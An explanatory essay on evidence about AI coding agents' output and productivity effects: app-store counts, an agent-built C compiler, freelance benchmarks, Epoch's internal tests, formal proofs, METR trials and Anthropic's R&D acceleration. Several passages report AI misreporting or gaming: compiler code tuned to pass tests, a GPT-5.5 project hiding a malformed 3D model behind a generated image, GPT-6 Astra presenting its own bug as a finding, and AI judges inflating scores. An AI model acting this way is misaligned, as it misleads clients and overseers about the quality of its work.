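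Average quality has probably fallen too, because faster development makes weaker ideas worth trying. Suppose an app that used to take 1,000 hours to build now takes 40. To earn $50 an hour, a developer used to have to expect $50,000 from the app, and now has to expect only $2,000. Many ideas are worth $2,000 but not $50,000. As people build them, the average new app gets worse, even though the good ideas are no worse than before. Pérez's stamp app, at $3,000 for a week's work, is a sensible project that hardly anyone would have started in 2020.

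Language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, according to research that Demirer and colleagues cite. Average quality fell, but readers gained from the many titles that each found a small audience. Demirer and colleagues looked for the same effect in apps and didn't see it, though in most of their data the number of new apps had not come close to tripling.

Slow discovery is the hardest to assess this early. Apple also approves apps by hand, and some developers complained of longer waits in 2026, though Apple said it consistently reviewed 90% of submissions within 48 hours.

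Spending is another measure of value. Revenue from in-app purchases on both stores rose 4.4% in the third quarter, while revenue from generative AI apps rose 103%, and ChatGPT earned more than any other app in the world. Much of the new money is therefore going to the AI products themselves, which doesn't measure spending on the apps people build with them. The 27% rise in revenue from utility apps is more encouraging, because Digital Today reports that utilities had become the second-largest category of new apps. But nobody has shown how much of that revenue went to new apps.

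Games released in the same year brought in 29% of Steam's revenue in the first half of 2024 and 21% in the first half of 2026, according to WN Hub's *Alinea Analytics on Steam Revenue*. Steam's total revenue was a record, so new games may not have earned less in absolute terms. If the total grew by 38%, new games earned about as much as before, but the money was split among more of them. GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* reports that almost none of the games with AI disclosures make money.

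### Are customers building software instead of buying it?

App stores measure whether strangers want a program, but an agent can also create value by letting a company build software it would otherwise have bought. Malo and colleagues looked for signs of this and found more evidence of people building alternatives than of people using them.

They chose 12 commercial products in advance, including Photoshop, Notion and Grammarly, and searched for open-source programs that do the same core job. They found 575 candidates, a third of which had appeared since February 2025. The screening relied partly on keywords, so the real number of alternatives is probably lower. In a smaller sample, the newer alternatives had a median of 4 contributors, compared with 167 for those that existed before ChatGPT, though the older projects have had longer to recruit.

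Customers were still buying packaged software, which rose from 46.3% of software investment in the US national accounts in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025. The share that organizations wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. This is a weak test because the accounts value in-house software largely by what it cost to produce.

Malo and colleagues also looked at installs through Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. Yearly installs of Notion, a notes and documents app, grew from 6,140 in 2019 to 60,782 in 2026, and AppFlowy, an open-source rival, had only 2.4% as many. Bruno, a free alternative to the developer tool Postman, was the exception, reaching 54% of Postman's installs. But Bruno predates ChatGPT, and Postman's installs more than doubled over the same years.

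By contrast, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey reported that their employer had passed up at least one software purchase, of a whole product or a single feature, because coding agents would let it make its own version. The survey ran in May and June 2026 and received 1,719 responses from 97 countries.

How big a shift this is depends on how many purchases an organization considers. If a typical organization considers 50 products or features in the period that respondents had in mind, and the decisions are independent, 32% of organizations would forgo at least one purchase even if agents displaced fewer than 1% of purchases. The survey also didn't check whether the organizations went on to build the tools, or whether the tools worked. The survey is still the best evidence so far that agents are changing what companies buy, but the change could easily be too small to show up in the investment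 figures.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked 13,338 developers who build software for their own organizations what they were making. 77.3% were making small scripts, and 63.0% were making internal tools for their team. Only 18.6% were replacing a paid product. If those answers are typical, most in-house software does jobs that nobody was selling a product for, and it would not appear in sales figures.

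### Software that the counts miss

Public counts miss private tools, which distorts estimates of value more than estimates of quantity. A tool that someone builds for their own daily work has at least one committed user from the start, unlike many new games on Steam. If agents are most useful for making such tools, public counts leave out their most useful output.

Demirer and colleagues used GitHub's internal records for November 2025 to check how much autonomous agent use is publicly visible. Their method for finding users in public repositories identified only 24.2% of them, and the rest had left no trace that an outsider could find. The visible users did most of their work with agents in public repositories, so the method describes them fairly well, but they may not resemble the other users.

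Even public code often has no sign that an agent wrote it. Users can turn off the signatures that agents leave on commits, as Robbes and colleagues note. Malo and colleagues counted 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. Claude Code accounted for 87% of them, but that share probably reflects signing habits as much as popularity. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues report that a search of GitHub in October 2025 found 2.7 million commits with Claude Code's email address and only 305 with Codex's. But about 2.1 million pull requests came from branches whose names began with "codex/", so counting only signed commits would have missed nearly all of Codex's work.

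A better approach is to look for several kinds of trace at once, and to look at new projects. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much!*, examined 12,794 projects created after August 2025. Each had at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and ten stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), so these weren't throwaway experiments. The researchers found traces of agents in 72% of the new projects, compared with 26% of older ones. Among the new projects with agent files or commits, agents had visibly helped with more than a fifth of the commits in 41% of them. These figures are probably too low, because many projects that had set up an agent showed no AI-assisted commits.

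The same study also gives sceptics some support, because the most common topics among the new projects were AI agents and tools for using them. Robbes and colleagues call this "dogfooding", meaning that people use coding agents to build better tools for coding agents. Ruthenis wouldn't have counted most of these projects in 2025, since he wanted to see ordinary software. They may still turn out to be valuable if the tools lead to better software elsewhere.

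### What the flat charts of 2025 predicted

The counts rose soon after the charts ended, as expected if Searls was right that the charts had stopped too early. If Judge's conclusion had been right, and had stayed right as the tools changed, the counts should have remained roughly flat. People who still cite the missing shovelware as evidence against coding agents are using out-of-date figures.

The number of packages grew slowly in the years of chat assistants, which suggests that Judge was right about the tools his data covered. He may have been wrong to expect the next year to look like the last two. But the surge could come from millions of newcomers who each make one small thing, without experienced programmers getting any faster, so it doesn't show that he should have believed claims of a tenfold speed-up.

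He said that if the tools worked, there would be a large number of new games that nobody plays, so pointing out that hardly anyone uses the new software doesn't defend his argument.

The empty games and unrated apps are much more relevant to Ruthenis's question, because he asked for useful software that wouldn't exist without AI. None of the public counts can settle that question, since they can't distinguish a good app that nobody has found from a bad one, and they leave out the private tools that are most likely to have a regular user. To answer it, someone would have to look at particular products, find out who relies on them, and check how much of the work the agents did.

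## Have agents produced anything valuable on their own?

Examining particular products only helps if it's clear what "on their own" means. A freelance programmer who turns a client's brief into a working program has worked alone by most people's standards, although the client chose the goal and checked the result. Someone who founds a software company does far more alone. People use the same phrase for both when they talk about agents, so it helps to ask five questions about each project:

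1. Who chose the goal?
2. Who specified what the result should do?
3. Who checked it?
4. Who released it?
5. Who maintains it?

Sometimes a person does the work because agents tried and failed, and sometimes because nobody let agents try. Only the first case counts against the agents' ability.

The test of value depends on the kind of work. A program for the public is valuable if people keep using it, and commissioned work is valuable if a client would pay for it. For research and technical work, the usual test is whether experts accept it. Even after a computer has checked a formal proof, only people can decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

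### A compiler that nobody needed

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how the copies wrote this large program in two weeks in early 2026.

Each agent ran in an endless loop, claiming a task, doing the work and merging its changes with the others'. It claimed a task by saving a text file, so that no other agent would take the same task. No agent was in charge, and none had internet access. After nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler. It could build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

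Carlini chose the goal and some features of the design, and left the coding to the agents. Most of his effort went into the tests and other feedback that showed the agents whether they were making progress, and he had to keep improving these. For example, when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini had GCC, an established free compiler, build most of the files and left only a random selection to the new compiler, so that each agent could look for a different fault. Near the end, the agents kept breaking old features as they added new ones, so he built stricter automatic checks.

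The agents didn't need a person to approve each change, but they probably wouldn't have got as far without someone noticing where they were stuck.

As a product, the compiler was worth very little. Even with every optimization turned on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC does with none. It also relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Carlini had built it to find the model's limits, and he thought he had nearly reached them. He tried hard to fix several remaining faults, but new features and repairs often broke something else.

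Lattner, who built Clang, one of GCC's main rivals, examined the code and its history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He called the new compiler a milestone and compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. Its conventional structure and detailed design documents should make the code easier to maintain. But several design choices looked like ways to pass the tests rather than solutions to the general problem, and he didn't expect the compiler to work well far beyond its test suite. He also wondered who would maintain all the software that agents would now write.

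Carlini and Lattner mostly agree. Carlini rated the code as reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. Judging by both accounts, the agents could build a large program but had trouble maintaining it. In this case they lacked the ability, since Carlini gave them every chance to continue.

But that limit was rising quickly. The earliest Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. So the difficulties agents had in early 2026 are a poor guide to what models in late 2026 can maintain.

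The compiler is also weaker evidence about original software than its size suggests. Lattner saw nothing new in it and thought Claude had effectively translated large parts of existing compilers into another programming language. He didn't consider this cheating, since he had learned from GCC himself. But there are few programs a customer might want that have such thorough examples to copy.

### Twelve apps in twelve days

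In the autumn of 2026, an open-source project called the Craft suite set out to imitate 12 commercial programs, including Photoshop, Word, Excel and AutoCAD. According to Malo and colleagues, it reached 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public history. The work may have taken longer, because several of the apps had some history before their public launch.

The project instructs its agents to work autonomously and to ask a person only about licensing, publishing or secrets such as passwords. At least 61% of the commits credit an AI tool, most often Claude Opus 5.5. One person reading 500 lines an hour full-time would need more than two and a half years to read all the code once, so people probably read little of it before it was added. The project relied on about 31,000 test functions and on the public. More than 2,000 outsiders reported problems or requested changes, and 876 proposed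 changes of their own.

People kept control of publishing because of a rule, so this doesn't show that the agents would have done it badly. People also had less to specify than usual, because anyone copying Photoshop can look at it to see what each feature should do.

The Craft suite's files had 4.1 million downloads. That figure includes automatic updates, so the number of people could be far smaller, but it is still much more attention than most new apps get. The download count doesn't show how many people use the programs for real work. In its own roadmaps, the project rates the apps between 38% and 62% ready for real work, with a median of 50%, and the press complained of missing features and heavy memory use. The suite is good evidence that agents and volunteers can attract an audience with a first version built very quickly, but it doesn't yet show whether they can complete the apps.

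Less famous projects now depend on agents just as heavily. In *Agentic Very Much!*, Robbes and colleagues grouped GitHub projects by the share of their commits that showed visible AI help. Among older projects, the number of projects fell steadily as the share rose. Among those started after August 2025, the number stayed flat and then rose above the 80% mark, so it had become fairly common for agents to help with nearly every change.

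This shows who wrote the code, which isn't one of the five questions. A developer could have planned each of those changes and read every line. The projects' GitHub stars don't show that anyone uses them, either. Many real projects consist mostly of code written by agents, but their records don't show that agents made any of them alone.

### Paid freelance work

Commissioned work offers a better test of value because a client has already paid a person to do it. The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which built the index with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, chose freelance jobs because each is a complete piece of work with a brief and a price. The median project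 took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200.

An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the client asked for. Human judges then compare its work with what the professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the agent's work at least as good.

The *Remote Labor Index* paper reported the first results in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three models in July 2026. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) repeats the figures Anthropic published in November.

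| Date | Agent's model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

With 240 projects, the 95% range for Fable 5.2 is roughly 35% to 48%, so chance can't explain its lead. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are only about one project apart. Fable 5's score is a little less certain than it looks because, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls interrupted its first run after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others.

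Better models account for only part of the rise. By July, the agents had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. This is a fair way to raise the score because anyone who hires an agent can do the same. It also means that agents did some of the checking.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, for which its average score was about right. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, between two and three times what human judges gave them. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5's 3D model was crude and malformed, and the attractive picture came from an image generator. A judge would have to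 open the 3D file to discover this.

The index is also a reason not to predict how agents will do at paid work from their time horizons. On METR's software tasks, agents fail more often when the task takes people longer, but on the freelance projects their success didn't fall as the jobs got longer. An agent may be unable to transcribe music that a professional can transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes coding that would take a person hours.

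Completing these projects is still easier than doing a job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that agents could replace a whole profession. A client had already decided what to make and written it down, and nobody had to maintain the result. But a score of 41% does mean that an agent can often do everything between the brief and the final check well enough for the work to be sold.

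### Could an agent earn a living?

If an agent ran a business, it would have to answer all five questions itself, and its accounts would show whether customers valued the result. Freelance work is an easier test, and rough arithmetic shows how close agents are to passing it.

The 240 projects were worth about $144,000, or $600 each on average. If an agent attempted every project, earned the full price whenever its work was good enough, and succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects, its average income per attempt would be $600 multiplied by its automation rate. Fable 5 would earn $95 per attempt. The Center for AI Safety allowed it to spend up to $150 on computing for each project, so it might well have lost money. Fable 5.2 would earn about $248, which leaves at least $98 after computing costs if the same spending limit applies.

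If Fable 5.2 succeeds mainly on small projects at $200 a job, it would earn only $83 per attempt and could lose as much as $67.

These figures also leave out the cost of finding clients and checking the work. An agent that delivers unacceptable work to almost six in ten clients would soon get a bad reputation, so someone would have to screen the work before delivery. An AI judge that passes two or three times as much work as it should couldn't do this reliably. A person could, but then the agent would no longer be running the business alone. Rivals using the same model would probably also push prices down.

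### An employer's standard

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own work, including graphic design and planning research. Each task had a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work, so they don't amount to two-thirds of an employee's output. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. An employee who did this would have taken up more of Epoch's time than they saved, at least until somebody found the mistake.

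By November the best score had risen, but no model yet met the standard for employees on any task. Hong found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

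Agents can average 82% without producing any acceptable work, because the chances of meeting each requirement multiply, as they do over the steps of a project. A model that meets each of 20 requirements 82% of the time meets all of them in only about 2% of attempts, but at 97% it would meet all of them in more than half. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why agents might remain unable to do a job for a long time and then suddenly become able to do it.

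The finding that no model passed any task is also weaker evidence against agents than it seems, because Epoch had dropped a task from the test that one of them could do. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. A basic chart is much less impressive than a compiler, but it is better evidence of value than either the compiler or the Craft suite, because an employer wanted it, accepted it and kept using the agent to make more.

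### Proofs that need no customers

AI's most impressive output has been in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so AI wasn't just disproving false conjectures.

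People contributed the problems, stating each one precisely and showing that it mattered by discussing it for years. A count of solved problems doesn't show how much help the models had with any particular proof, but the answers are clearly valuable to experts even if no customer pays for them.

Other proofs started from an argument that people had already found. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form that a computer can check. According to Hinchcliffe, this took a system of roughly 1,000 agents, which would add up to about 30,000 hours of work if they all ran the whole time. Andrew Wiles first proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents' contribution was to make the proof checkable. Anthropic says that the models also solved two open problems in the physics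 of black holes.

Proofs can be useful to programmers too. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. It had to fix bugs in some of them first. Such work used to be slow. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years. People who already use a library can benefit from a proof without finding or installing anything new.

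But a proof covers only the properties someone chose to prove. A proof for one of the 123 libraries guarantees that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, and it can't show that the library does what its users want. The organizers still had to choose the project, and people had written the libraries.

The table compares the cases.

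| Work | Who set the goal and specification? | Who checked it? | Who released and maintains it? | Evidence of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Carlini, with existing compilers as a model | Tests that Carlini found or built | Carlini released it, and agents struggled to maintain it | An expert's respect, but no need for the product |
| Craft suite | Its authors, with commercial programs as a model | Automatic tests and volunteers | People control publishing, while agents and volunteers do the upkeep | Many downloads, but unknown regular use |
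| Freelance projects | Clients | A critic agent, then human judges | Nobody needed to | Clients had paid for the same work |
| Epoch's basic charts | Epoch's staff | Epoch's staff | Epoch's staff | Partly automated in daily work |
| Proofs about software | Anthropic and Theorem | A computer | Anthropic and Theorem announced them, and changed code may need new proofs | Better security for existing software |
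| Open mathematical problems | Mathematicians | Computers or mathematicians | A correct proof needs no upkeep | Experts had wanted the answers for years |

### Why did mathematics come first?

AI solved famous mathematical problems before it produced a hit app, even though most people can't understand the problems and amateurs have made successful apps. Mathematical problems have clear goals, their solutions can be easy to check, and solving them doesn't require winning users.

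Cheap checking matters most. Suppose that each attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *c*, and a share *q* of attempts succeed. The expected cost of getting one success is then

(a + c) / q

A model that is usually wrong can be very productive at writing formal proofs, which a computer can check for almost nothing, but useless at designing apps, which an expert has to check. If an attempt costs $10 and one in a hundred succeeds, each success costs about $1,000 with computer checking. It costs $11,000 if an expert paid $100 an hour has to spend an hour on each attempt.

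The same reasoning explains which software agents produced first. Carlini's agents could run test suites and compare their results with GCC's, and the Craft suite could be compared with the products it copied. Lattner observed that AI coding works best when success is easy to measure, and that no test suite exists for a new idea.

A new app also has to compete with other apps for a nearly fixed number of downloads, whereas a proof only has to be correct. If models solve 100 different open problems, each solution is as valuable as it would be if it were the only one.

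### What scarce products can't show

AI's solutions to 32 famous mathematics problems show that it was good at some difficult intellectual work in the autumn of 2026, despite its lack of hit apps. A lack of successful products is about as likely if models are weak at everything as if they are very strong wherever a computer can check the answer. The solutions are evidence that models are strong where answers can be checked.

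A sceptic can accept all this and reply that choosing goals and judging quality are capabilities too. People chose the goal in every case in the table. If agents do well only after someone has found a worthwhile problem and a reliable way to recognize a solution, they lack much of what makes a good engineer or scientist valuable.

The fact that people set the agents' goals is a strong objection to the claim that agents create valuable things from nothing, but a weak one to the claim that they can do a day's work alone, because employers also give their staff goals. It's also hard to tell how much of the pattern reflects ability, since hardly any of these projects asked an agent to choose its own goal. Epoch's research tasks are the closest to an exception. The models suggested promising directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

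Judging quality is a bigger problem, because an agent that can't judge when its work is good enough needs a supervisor. The models Epoch tested rated their own work above better human work, and the AI judge of freelance projects scored them far too highly. These are failures of ability, and even a large number of mathematical proofs doesn't make up for them, because a proof checker judges the proofs.

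Agents' weakness at work that can't be checked automatically may not be permanent. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects, where no automatic checker can tell them whether a client will like an animation or a floor plan. The best score still rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. If agents could improve only where such a checker exists, as it does for proofs, their scores should have stayed near the bottom.

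## How much AI speeds up developers and AI laboratories

An agent can be useful even if it finishes nothing alone, by making the person using it faster. METR measured this with a randomized trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

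Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

### Why people stopped trusting self-reports

The developers' mistake about their own speed has mattered more to later debates than the slowdown. They thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but they actually took 1.19 times as long, so the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Before the trial, a programmer's own account of working faster had seemed like reasonable evidence. Afterwards, Judge began timing his own work, and sceptics could cite the trial to anyone who reported a gain.

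The trial is a good reason to doubt someone who remembers being 1.3 times as fast, but a weaker reason to doubt a claimed 5x speedup, because dividing 5 by the error found in the trial, a factor of 1.5, still leaves more than 3x. Nobody knows whether the error is the same for other people and newer tools.

The slowdown applies to a small group using tools that were soon out of date. These developers already knew their projects well, which left less for AI to add. One of them later said they had kept important or daunting tasks out of the trial for fear of having to do them without AI. Withholding tasks was a minor problem in early 2025, but it nearly ruined METR's next trial.

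### How a useful tool ruins its own trial

METR began a follow-up study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The table gives the results METR (2026) published the following February, along with the speed-ups they imply.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
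| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR still thinks that AI probably sped these developers up, and that the true gains were larger than its estimates.

One reason is that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, so the people who expected the most from AI were the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too.

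Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they weren't submitting some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

A few missing tasks can hide most of the gain from AI, which weakens METR's suggestion that the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks are missing. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 19.1 with AI, a speed-up of 2x. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial measures a speed-up of only 1.05x.

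As AI improves, people will refuse to do more and more tasks without it, so the measured speedup could stay small while the real one grows. Developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, that would also hide some of the speedup. Time was hard to record accurately because people worked on other things while an agent was running.

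One solution is to let everybody use AI and compare models, as METR did in its later trial of Fable 5 against Opus 4.6. Developers had less reason to refuse because nobody had to go without AI. But multiplying that trial's 1.8x by the 1.22x from the returning developers wouldn't give the total gain from AI, because the people and the work were different.

Another way to avoid this problem is to study records of what agents did. According to METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng examined 5,305 Claude Code sessions from METR's technical staff to estimate an upper limit on their productivity gains. At best, such records can show how long the same work would have taken by hand, but not whether anyone would have bothered to do it.

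### Faster work and more valuable work

Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on work that AI doesn't speed up, and 10 hours using AI to build side tools that would have taken 90 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 120 hours instead of 40, so the speed-up is 3x. But if the tools are only as useful as 20 more hours on the main work would have been, the week's output is worth 50 hours of main work instead of 40, a gain of 1.25x.

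METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about AI's effect on their speed and on the value of their work. The median reported speed-up was 3x, while the three questions about value gave medians between 1.4x and 2x. Looking back to March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown, the typical respondent estimated a 1.3x gain in value.

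These are self-reports, and some seem too high. Seven people answered at least 10x to two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have learned from the trial how easily people misjudge their own gains, or they may have overcorrected.

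The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. That suggests people value the tools, but it is a poor measure of productivity because their employers get most of the benefit. The sample wasn't typical of programmers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code.

### The 4x survey at Anthropic

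AI companies should be among the first to see large speed-ups, because their staff get the newest models before anyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic published a staff survey in the system card (a document about a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. The geometric mean of the reported productivity gains was 4x. METR describes the survey as a poll of 130 people on the workplace chat service Slack.

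Anthropic's earlier surveys had fewer than 20 respondents. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that one of them provided little evidence about risk because of its small size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt explained why he doubted the 4x figure. Taken literally, it would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as if all its technical staff did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. He roughly estimated the speedup at 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. He believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail would also give a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x.

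He couldn't tell what the staff had meant, because Anthropic hadn't published the question. They might have estimated how much longer their current tasks would take without AI. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys do this, which would inflate the result, since staff take on many of those tasks only because AI makes them quick. Or they might have compared AI with hiring more people. Four times as many employees would be much less useful than the same employees working four times as fast, because some research steps have to wait for others and larger teams spend more time coordinating.

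Even a real 4x wouldn't make AI progress four times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and some progress comes simply from larger training runs. Greenblatt guesses that better algorithms account for two-thirds of progress and larger training runs for the rest. If everyone works L times as fast but has the same computing power for experiments, his estimate of overall progress is

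⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

times the normal rate. With L equal to 4 this comes to about 1.75x, and doubling the pace of progress takes an L of about 5.3. He is unsure about the exponent and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which makes a big difference:

| Speed-up of all staff work (L) | Progress if exponent is 0.3 | If it is 0.55 | If it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2.1x |
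| 10x | 1.7x | 2.7x | 3.7x |

Anthropic observed a 4x productivity gain in its survey, and said that doubling the pace of progress would require roughly ten times that, or about 40x. Greenblatt thought a true 40x gain would far more than double the pace. So either Anthropic had a very different view of how research works, or its survey's 4x figure didn't measure what it appeared to.

A true 4x would have cut his median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from four years to about 1.3 years. An automated coder arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Most of the change in his forecast would have come from learning that the models were already further along than he had thought, and less from expecting them to improve faster.

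### Eight times as much code

Anthropic has also published a figure that doesn't depend on opinion. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the number is still informative. Kwa (2026) argues that if new lines of code are as good and as concise as old ones, every standard economic model he tried gives a speed-up of more than 2x for Anthropic's researchers. In a simple model where code has a weight of *s* in research output, eight times as much code multiplies that output by 8^s, which is more than 2 when *s* is above one-third. Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

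The new code probably isn't equivalent, though. In the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, AI tools were associated with about 17 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases. Anthropic's engineers may use agents better than most people, but wordy code could inflate their line count too.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Another approach is to measure how quickly the models improve instead of measuring the staff. METR did this inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on internal data and held about 15 interviews.

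METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

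When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The index is also becoming less reliable at the top, because the best models already get nearly full marks on many of Anthropic's tests.

Part of the rise could be a single jump. Anthropic introduced a larger class of model with Mythos, and a bigger model can raise scores once without speeding up later progress. The LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the data quite well (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change in slope.

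### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, so AI must have helped mostly by assisting human researchers.

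Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back. Anthropic said that publishing this material could help other AI developers speed up. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the redactions also cover METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

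METR had some reasons to be cautious about criticizing Anthropic. It takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access and acknowledged that it could lose that access by objecting to redactions. One team member had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic's figures were close to METR's, though the public version sounded more modest. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

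A one-time gain from training models to reason is a good rival explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Agents were far too weak then to have caused that. The rise in Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and the writer nostalgebraist asks why this shouldn't be the same gain arriving later (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account, as it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

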